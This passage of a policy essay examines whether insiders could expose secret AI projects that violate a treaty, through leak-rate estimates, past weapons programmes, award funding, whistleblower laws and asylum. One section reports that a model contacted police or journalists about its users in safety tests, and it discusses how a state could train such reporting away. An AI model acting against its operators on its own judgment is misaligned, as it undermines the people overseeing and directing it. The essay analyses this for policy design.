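Grimes's result, which journalists have cited as evidence that conspiracies fail, concerns groups of thousands. At his lowest estimated leak rate, 313 people could keep a secret for 40 years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. If that rate applied to secret AI projects, the sceptics would be right that insiders are unlikely to expose a small one.

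But that estimate may be far too low. Grimes did not know how many people had known about PRISM, so he used the NSA's entire staff of about 30,000. He chose this figure to make secrecy look as easy as possible. Hagen objects that an institution's size has little to do with how many of its employees could discover a particular secret. If only 100 people had known about PRISM, the same method would give a rate of 0.12%, enough for an even chance of exposing the 300-person project.

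The rate could also be too high, because Grimes could study only secrets that came out. Hagen points out that nobody can count the ones that never did. Grimes accepts that this may bias his estimate, but thinks his high estimates of how many people were involved more than offset it. We cannot tell which error is larger without knowing how many people were actually involved and how many secrets were kept.

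Grimes also made a mathematical mistake. In some of his graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed this out three days after publication in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. The mistake affected only groups that shrink as members die or leave, so his results for groups of constant size still stand. Grimes (2016) fixed the formula in *Correction*.

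Another reader in the same discussion made the more damaging criticism that Grimes had only three estimates, one of them more than 50 times the others, which could hardly support a general rate. Grimes reused his lowest rate in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

### Why the rate would not stay constant

*Suspicious conspiracy theories* (Dentith, 2022) discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of defectibility. A conspiracy is defectible if its members would lose little and gain much by revealing it. Dentith adds that defectibility can change. A new government may reward a confession that the previous one would have punished, and organisers who expect defections may threaten to kill anyone who talks. Awards and asylum are meant to make secret AI projects more defectible, so a leak rate estimated from scandals where nobody offered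 them may be too low for a treaty that does.

Participants are also unlikely to act independently, because they share the same guards, leaders and beliefs. Suppose half of all secret projects are so well run that p is 0.01%, while in the other half it is 0.22%. The average is still close to 0.12%. But with 300 people over two years, the chance of exposure is 6% for the well-run projects and 73% for the others. The overall chance is therefore 40% instead of 50%. The projects that remain hidden would mostly be the well-run ones.

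Staff turnover makes exposure more likely, because people who leave still know the secret. If 60 of the 300 left each year and the project replaced them, 600 people would know about it after five years. With p at 0.01%, this turnover would raise the chance of exposure over those five years from 14% to about 20%. An organiser can avoid this by forbidding people to leave, but that may give them a new reason to talk.

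A leak also has to reach someone who believes it. Hagen notes that apparent confessions often fail to settle whether a conspiracy happened, because false confessions are also common. If only one leak in three led to exposure, the leak rate would have to be about 0.35%, rather than 0.12%, for the 300-person project to have an even chance of being exposed.

Leaders could try to raise the rate by telling staff that no order excuses a violation. Scher gives the example of James Schlesinger, who ordered all CIA employees to report activities outside the agency's charter when he was its director in 1973. A leader who was secretly breaking an AI agreement might give such an order for show, but some employees might still take it seriously, and the project's organisers would have to explain to every recruit why it did not apply to them.

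### What exposed secret weapons programmes

Past weapons programmes offer a more direct comparison than the scandals Grimes studied, since governments ran them and guarded them closely.

| Programme | What brought it to light | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli nuclear weapons | Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, told a newspaper in 1986 | 20 years after the first weapon |
| Soviet biological weapons | Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director, defected in 1989; Ken Alibek, a senior manager, left for the United States in 1992 | 16 and 19 years after the programme's main organisation was set up |
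| Iraqi biological weapons | UN inspectors forced a partial admission in July 1995; Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the programme, defected in August | 10 years after Iraq revived the programme |
| Iranian uranium enrichment at Natanz | An exiled opposition group announced it in August 2002 | 17 years after Iran began work on centrifuges, but only about two after construction started at Natanz |
| South African nuclear weapons | President F. W. de Klerk announced in 1993 that the country had built and dismantled them | 14 years after the first weapon |

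Vanunu comes closest to the ordinary employee treaty designers have in mind. He secretly photographed the nuclear centre near Dimona, left his job in 1985 and took the pictures to the Sunday Times in London. Before the newspaper published them, Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was not reporting a breach of it, and he had no international body to protect him.

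According to the Sunday Times, only about 150 of Dimona's 2,700 employees were allowed into the underground plant where he had worked. By Grimes's method, one exposure in 20 years among 150 people implies a yearly rate of about 0.024% per person. Counting all 2,700 lowers the rate to 0.0013%. Even the higher rate is only a fifth of the rate that would give the 300-person AI project an even chance of exposure within two years.

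Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel were all senior defectors. Pasechnik ran an institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain during a trip to France. Alibek left after the Soviet Union collapsed, when leaving was less dangerous. Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and fled to Jordan after a family feud. He spoke to UN inspectors, but few projects will have a manager with his reasons for leaving. He returned to Iraq the following February and was killed within days.

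His case also shows that a true report may not be believed in full. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, which was largely correct. Eight years later the United States and its allies invaded, relying partly on Curveball's made-up account of weapons factories.

Nobody has established who discovered Natanz. The opposition group said it had sources inside Iran, but foreign intelligence agencies may have supplied the information, so the case shouldn't count as whistleblowing.

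The Soviet case is the sceptics' best evidence against the argument that a large workforce makes exposure likely. Tens of thousands of people worked in the biological weapons programme, which the Soviet Union expanded after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. If 30,000 took part, Grimes's method gives a leak rate of about 1.5 in a million per person per year, lower than any of his own estimates. Many of the workers were employed under the cover of civilian medicine and may not have known what the programme was for, so the rate among those who did know was probably higher.

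South Africa's bomb programme was closer in size to the AI project in the calculation. According to the physicist David Albright, about 100 people worked on building the bombs at the beginning of the 1980s, and 300 by 1989. If each had a 0.12% chance per year of exposing the programme, and the workforce grew steadily over ten years, there was only a 9% chance that nobody would expose it. Yet the government kept the bombs secret until it chose to reveal them. Other countries had been suspicious since 1977, when the Soviet Union spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, but no employee publicly confirmed that the bombs existed.

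The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had more than 100,000 workers at its peak. The US public learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Japan in August 1945. The Soviet government knew much earlier, because Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and other insiders passed it secrets, mainly out of political conviction. A secret AI project might likewise leak to a rival's intelligence service long before anyone told a verifying body, and the rival might prefer copying the work to reporting it.

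These cases weaken the claim that a large project is bound to leak within a few years. They are less useful for judging a reward programme, because none of these insiders had a treaty body offering money, a private channel and asylum for their families. In several cases, other evidence had already raised suspicion. American spy planes had photographed Dimona, a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk had pointed to a Soviet weapons laboratory, and UN inspectors had traced Iraq's imports of material for growing bacteria. The insiders added details and proof that instruments could not supply. That fits the treaty designers' plan to combine several methods better than it fits Rotblat's hope that citizens would catch what inspectors had missed entirely.

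### Whether exposure would come in time

Exposing a secret nuclear weapons programme after 20 years can still be useful, because a government can dismantle the weapons. But an AI model can be copied onto a few drives, and inspectors who arrived after it was finished could never be sure they had found every copy. More generally, Hagen notes that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until the organisers have achieved their aim.

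How long a secret AI project must stay hidden depends on its chips. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, 10,000 of them would pass MIRI's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. A run 100 times as large would take 116 days. If each of 300 people had a 0.12% chance per year of leaking, the chance of exposure in that time would be 11%. For a 50% chance of exposure, the yearly rate per person would have to be about 0.7%.

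A state could use 1,000 chips instead, which are harder to find from outside. The larger run would then take 3.2 years, and the chance that one of the 300 people exposed it would rise to 68%. Insiders are therefore more likely to expose a small cluster, because it has to stay secret for longer, while satellites and intelligence agencies are more likely to detect a big one.

Construction gives insiders extra time to report a project. If 200 people spent 18 months building a hidden data centre, and each had a 0.12% chance per year of exposing it, there would be a 30% chance that at least one did so before the first chip was switched on. This estimate assumes the workers knew the data centre was illegal. A state could tell them it was for weather forecasting, or put the chips in an existing military data centre. The verifying body could counter such a cover story by teaching construction and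 electrical firms what an AI data centre looks like and which sites are registered.

The pace of AI progress makes a delay in exposure more serious. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. If a secret project kept up that pace, its systems could handle tasks eight times as long after one year and about 500 times as long after three years, the median duration of wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's cases. A project with few chips would probably advance more slowly, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

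### Fewer people to report

AI companies are already handing part of their research to AI systems. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. In September it estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

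These are the companies' own claims, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. They also measure work rather than jobs, so a company might keep all its researchers and use AI to do more research. A state that cared more about secrecy than speed could instead do the same research with fewer people.

Suppose automation let the organiser run the project with 30 people instead of 300. For an even chance of exposure within two years, each person would need about a 1.1% chance of leaking per year, almost ten times as high as with 300 people. The organiser could also vet 30 people more thoroughly and use AI to read everything they wrote.

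Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at research, a secret project will need only computing power, not human experts. It would still need people to obtain and run the machines. Baker and colleagues think leaders, construction and maintenance workers, and people who oversee the AI systems may remain. The typical insider would then be a technician or a guard, which strengthens the case for paying for simple facts such as an address or a chip's serial number.

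But such a project might also need few machines. Scher observes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, and that smaller ones can run on consumer hardware. Someone who already had a capable model could use it to look for better training methods without building a data centre. A reporting programme would have almost nobody to recruit in a project like that. Scher's list of possible mechanisms includes preventing such models from being developed or spreading.

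### Could AI systems report violations?

Training AI systems to report violations becomes more important if those systems replace the people who might have reported them. Baker and colleagues mention this possibility only in a footnote, as an extra obstacle for violators.

Some systems have already behaved this way without a treaty. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the police or journalists about apparent wrongdoing by its users in safety tests. This happened when testers gave it tools such as email and told it to act boldly. Anthropic warned that the behaviour could misfire if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

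A secret state project could easily prevent such reports. It could disconnect its computers from the internet. It could also train the system further so that it doesn't report, which might take only one or two trusted engineers. And it could compartmentalise the work more strictly than with human staff, by giving each copy of the system a small piece of the project and erasing its memory afterwards.

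Using many copies of one model would not solve this, because they will tend to respond to the same lie in the same way, whereas engineers have different consciences and different friends. If a false permit from the verifying body deceived one copy, it would probably deceive most of them. In the leak calculation, a thousand copies would therefore count as closer to one witness than to a thousand.

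False reports would be a greater problem at companies that obey the law. Suppose AI systems carry out ten million engineering tasks a day and wrongly report one in a million. The verifying body would then receive 3,650 false reports a year. It could ask the systems to attach evidence, but that evidence might include a company's confidential code. A government would be unlikely to accept software that could send such material to a foreign inspector.

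The proposal also faces a safety objection, because it would train AI systems to act against their operators' wishes when the systems judge it right, and the treaty's purpose is to keep AI under human control. A safer version would let the system stop work and alert a human inspector through a channel the operator had agreed to. Declared companies could accept this as part of the automated code review that Scher recommends for them, but a government running a secret laboratory would leave it out.

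## Who would pay and protect the insider?

The SEC pays whistleblowers with money it has collected from violators. A state that breaks an AI treaty may never pay a fine, so a verifying body would need another source of money to reward people for exposing secret state projects. It would also have to protect people whose own government might prosecute them as spies.

### Four sources of money

Fines are the simplest source of award money when a company breaks the law in a country that enforces it, but legal limits on fines also limit the awards. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If California paid whistleblowers up to 30% of the penalty, as the SEC does, one violation could earn them at most $300,000. The European Union's AI Act allows regulators to fine companies that provide general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide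 annual turnover. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, and a 10% award from that fine would be $60 million. The researcher in the earlier example, who needed an award of $20 million, could get enough only under the European limit.

A fund that treaty members paid into would not depend on fines. If members divided the contributions as the United Nations divides its regular budget, the United States would pay 22% and China about 20%. The two countries most likely to have a secret project would then be the largest contributors, and either could stop paying after an embarrassing report. If both stopped, a $100 million fund would shrink to about $58 million, enough for two awards of $20 million but not three. The body could reduce this risk by collecting several years of contributions in advance.

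Szilard wanted the accused government to pay, but it could refuse. Requiring each state to deposit money when it joined the treaty would avoid that problem. The tribunal that Iran and the United States created in 1981 to settle claims between them is a partial precedent. They put $1 billion of Iranian money that Washington had frozen into an account at a Dutch bank, to pay Americans who won their cases. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The account paid claimants for years, but from late 1992 Iran let the balance stay below the minimum. A fund for an AI treaty would be harder to set up, because the money would not already be frozen and states would have to hand it over.

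A deposit would raise the insider's chance of payment in the earlier example from 24% to 34%, above the 25% she needed, because the money would already be in an account and nobody would have to collect it. The deposit would hardly deter a government that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions, but it could still be enough to pay a whistleblower.

A government can pay informants a flat reward without a fine or a treaty. The US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme has offered money for information about terrorism since 1984, and now also covers subjects such as foreign cyberattacks. It has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people, an average of about $2 million. In 2003 it paid $30 million to an informant who revealed where Saddam Hussein's sons were hiding. The secretary of state decides who gets the money, and courts cannot review the decision. The programme is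 also limited to threats to the United States, so it might pay a Chinese engineer for exposing a Chinese laboratory but would not pay an American who exposed a laboratory at home.

A verifying body could combine two of these sources. It would pay the whistleblower from the members' fund as soon as inspectors confirmed a violation, then reimburse the fund from the violator's deposit. That way, she would not have to wait for the accused state to pay.

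### The chip-smuggling bill

The closest thing to an award programme for AI is a US bill about chip smuggling. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces US restrictions on exporting the country's best AI chips to China. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, the bill's sponsor, has cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

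The bureau has sometimes depended on outsiders to discover violations. An article in Lawfare reports that a private research firm, TechInsights, found that a chip sold by the Chinese company Huawei appeared to come from TSMC's factories in violation of US rules. By the time TSMC reported this to the US authorities, millions of chips had gone to China. The bureau is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it acted knowingly. An employee with access to internal emails might be able to supply that evidence.

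Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (Congressional Record, 2026), a whistleblower whose original information led to a fine could receive 10–30% of the amount the Commerce Department collected. She could report anonymously, though the department could require her name before paying her. She would have to submit her information under penalty of perjury. Within 60 days, the department would have to decide whether her report was credible and, if it was, open a formal investigation. It would then update her at least every 90 days.

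The bill has no equivalent of the SEC's $1 million threshold, so a fine of $200,000 could earn her $20,000–60,000. Export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, so a $100 million smuggling operation could in theory lead to a $200 million fine and an award of $20–60 million. But smugglers often use shell companies with few assets, and if Commerce collected only $1 million of that fine, the award would be $100,000–300,000.

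Even a successful whistleblower could not be sure of payment. The SEC must pay anyone who qualifies, whereas under this bill the commerce secretary "may" do so. Commerce can also punish companies in ways that raise no money. In November 2026 it added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to US technology. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. If listing were a company's only punishment, the insider who exposed it would get nothing.

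Megaspeed's case also shows that a deadline for opening an investigation does little to guarantee a quick outcome. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents had been investigating the company for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025, and the listing came about a year later. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The bill would only require Commerce to finish an investigation within "a reasonable amount of time".

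Fines from whistleblowers' cases would go into a dedicated fund, which would pay the awards and the cost of handling reports. IAPS, in *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, expects the programme to pay for itself through new penalties. At the end of each year, any money not needed for expenses or outstanding awards would go to the Treasury, so the fund could not build up a reserve like the SEC's $319 million. It would not need one because its awards would come from fines that Commerce had already collected, but a treaty fund that paid for exposing states would need a reserve.

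Foreigners could also claim awards under the bill, including a warehouse clerk in Shenzhen who reported smuggled servers to Washington. Breaking US criminal law to obtain the information would generally disqualify her, but breaking Chinese secrecy law would not. The bill would do much less to protect her. If her employer dismissed her, she could sue in a US court for her job and double back pay, but that would be of little use against a Chinese company. The bill offers no visa or asylum, and Commerce could give a foreign police force information that identified her if the force promised to keep it confidential.

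The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. A month earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version by 43 votes to 1, according to WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House received the Senate's version on 21 May and was still holding it at the desk in early June, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

The whistleblower bill could also have passed as part of the annual defence bill, but other chip measures had more support. In June, a group of policy analysts and advocates asked Congress to include five export-control measures in the defence bill. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) does not list the whistleblower bill among them. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders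 had agreed to include three measures, which would block sales of advanced chips, restrict sales of the machines that make them, and require a way of tracking exported chips. Eastland did not mention the whistleblower bill, so it was probably left out, but the final text was not yet public. If Congress has not passed the whistleblower bill by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

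### What AI insiders have now

Several laws already protect people who report dangers at AI companies, and a US federal bill would protect more of them, but none of these measures offers an award.

| Law or channel | Who can use it | What they can report | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill, still pending in early November 2026) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; serious dangers to public safety, public health or national security; security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology | No award; double back pay after retaliation |
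| SB 53 (California) | Employees of the largest AI developers who assess or manage critical safety risks | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | No award |
| New York labour law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors, in any industry | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | No award |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, job applicants and others with a work connection | Violations of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | No award; member states may offer financial help |
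| EU AI Office channel | People with a professional connection to a provider of AI models | Suspected violations of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish | No award |

New York's RAISE Act sets safety rules for advanced AI developers from January 2027. The state's general labour law would cover an employee who reported a violation of the Act, which adds no whistleblower protection of its own.

SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 100 times the ban threshold in MIRI's draft. A technician who repairs servers would probably fall outside its definition of a protected employee, although California's general labour law would protect her if she reported a crime. SB 53 also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through particular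 routes such as help with biological weapons. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends protecting reports of serious danger however the harm might arise.

Ganz and Koch point out that many older laws protect only people who report a violation, which nobody can do if no law forbids the dangerous conduct. A national law banning training above a certain limit would solve this problem for people who report illicit AI projects, but other problems would remain, including the way AI companies pay their staff. Engineers at Anthropic report median total pay of about $557,000 a year, with between 44% and 57% of it in shares or other equity. If a court doubled a dismissed engineer's back pay but left out her equity, she could receive as little as $479,000 for each lost year, less than she would have earned by staying. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably count the equity, but they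 want the law to guarantee it.

A foreign researcher who loses her job may also have to leave the United States before a court hears her retaliation complaint. Ganz and Koch would let her stay temporarily if there were reasonable cause to believe her report. They would also treat any dismissal or demotion within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer could prove otherwise. They recommend no awards for reporting. They would set fines for retaliation as a share of the company's revenue and, ideally, pay them to the person harmed, so an insider would receive money only if her employer retaliated.

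For now, an AI insider can earn a government award only if the wrongdoing also falls under another law. For example, the SEC could pay her if her company had misled investors about its safety tests. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, offers defence grants and helps insiders find lawyers, some of whom work for free. It also lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. An engineer who isn't sure whether a training run is dangerous could get an opinion before risking her job.

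### Reporting one's own government

These protections mostly do not extend to state secrets. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the whistleblower directive leaves each country's rules on classified information in place. An engineer in a secret European state laboratory would get little protection from either law.

In the United States, the Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for giving national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it. Passing it to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in some cases, death. Courts have not accepted public interest as a defence. Intelligence staff can lawfully take concerns to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees of Congress, but not to an international body. In China, supplying state secrets or intelligence to organisations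 abroad usually carries a sentence of five to ten years, and can bring life imprisonment or death in the worst cases. Both countries would have to amend these laws before a promise of protection meant much to their citizens.

An insider who escapes may leave relatives behind. In 2018, Chinese authorities stopped two American siblings, Victor and Cynthia Liu, from leaving the country to pressure their father, a former bank executive accused of fraud, into returning. They did not get home until 2021. MIRI's draft promises relatives safe transit, but other countries can't provide it unless the insider's government lets the family leave. It would be safest for the family to leave first, on some ordinary pretext, and for the insider to report afterwards. However, this would delay the report, and a sudden family holiday may make security staff suspicious.

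She would usually have to leave her country before she could apply for asylum. The United States does not accept asylum applications at its embassies, so she would need to reach American soil. She would also have to show that she feared persecution for a reason that refugee law recognises, such as her political opinion, and that her government was not just enforcing a secrecy law. A US appeals court held in 2000 that exposing government corruption can count as political activity, which would help her. A treaty that made reports like hers lawful would help more, because a government that prosecuted her would be violating its own treaty commitment.

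Vanunu's case shows that other governments may not want to take in a whistleblower. Israel released him in 2004 but barred him from leaving the country. He asked Norway for asylum that year, and it refused because he had not applied from Norwegian territory. Documents released in 2008 suggested that ministers were also worried about offending Israel. A treaty duty to admit whistleblowers would make refusal harder to justify, though admitting them would still risk offending their home governments.

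The US S visa is meant for informants but fits AI insiders badly. Each year it lets up to 200 people with important information about criminal organisations stay in the country, and up to 50 with information about terrorism. A law enforcement agency has to request it, so the insider cannot apply for it herself. Her spouse, children and parents may qualify too. A witness against a chip-smuggling network might get one, but an engineer from a foreign state's AI laboratory would probably belong to neither category. The 1949 law on defectors would suit her better, but it would make the CIA responsible for her, and that would support her government's claim that she was a spy.

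Her government can also pay people to expose her. Under 2022 rules from China's Ministry of State Security, citizens can receive up to 10,000 yuan for a useful report of a national security threat and 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) or more for an especially important one. The ministry promises to keep their names secret and to protect them and their close relatives if reporting endangers them. China's counter-espionage law also requires people to report spying. Like Clark and Sohn's clause, the Chinese system combines money, protection and a duty to report, but for the opposite purpose.

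The Chinese rewards can be effective even if they are smaller than a treaty body's awards. An engineer who exposes a secret laboratory risks prison, while a colleague who turns her in risks almost nothing, so $14,000 may be enough to persuade him. Suppose she has to confide in three people to get evidence and move her family abroad. If each has a 10% chance of reporting her, there is a 27% chance that at least one will. Treaty designers could reduce this danger by letting her report alone, with only an address or a serial number she remembers.

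### Would two rival states accept the payments?

A government that intends to comply might accept awards for its own citizens if it expected to learn more about its rival than the rival learned about it. Chinese officials could reasonably expect a programme with the United States to reveal more Chinese secrets than American ones, because an award of $10 million would be worth more to someone on a Chinese salary, and more Chinese researchers would want to settle in the United States than Americans in China. Chinese officials already have reason to suspect American offers, since in 2025 the CIA published videos in Mandarin encouraging them to contact it.

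American officials would find Chinese money just as hard to accept. If members funded awards according to the UN scale, China would pay about a fifth of any award to an American engineer who exposed a US laboratory. A prosecutor could easily portray that as payment for espionage.

Paying each award from a deposit made by the whistleblower's own state would remove this objection, because nobody would be taking a rival's money. The treaty could also limit awards to people who report to the verifying body. MIRI's draft protects people who go to another member state instead, but paying them too would make the programme very hard to distinguish from recruiting spies. Neither rule would satisfy a government that objects to its citizens revealing secrets at all.

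Awards for exposing companies seem much easier to agree on. The United States already pays for reports of corporate fraud, and Chinese market regulators pay up to 1 million yuan, about $140,000, for reports of serious business violations. Neither government has much reason to let a private company secretly train a forbidden model. The two could therefore begin with awards for reports about companies, and offer people who expose state laboratories only protection and asylum. Insiders at state laboratories, who have the most to lose, would then have no financial incentive to report.
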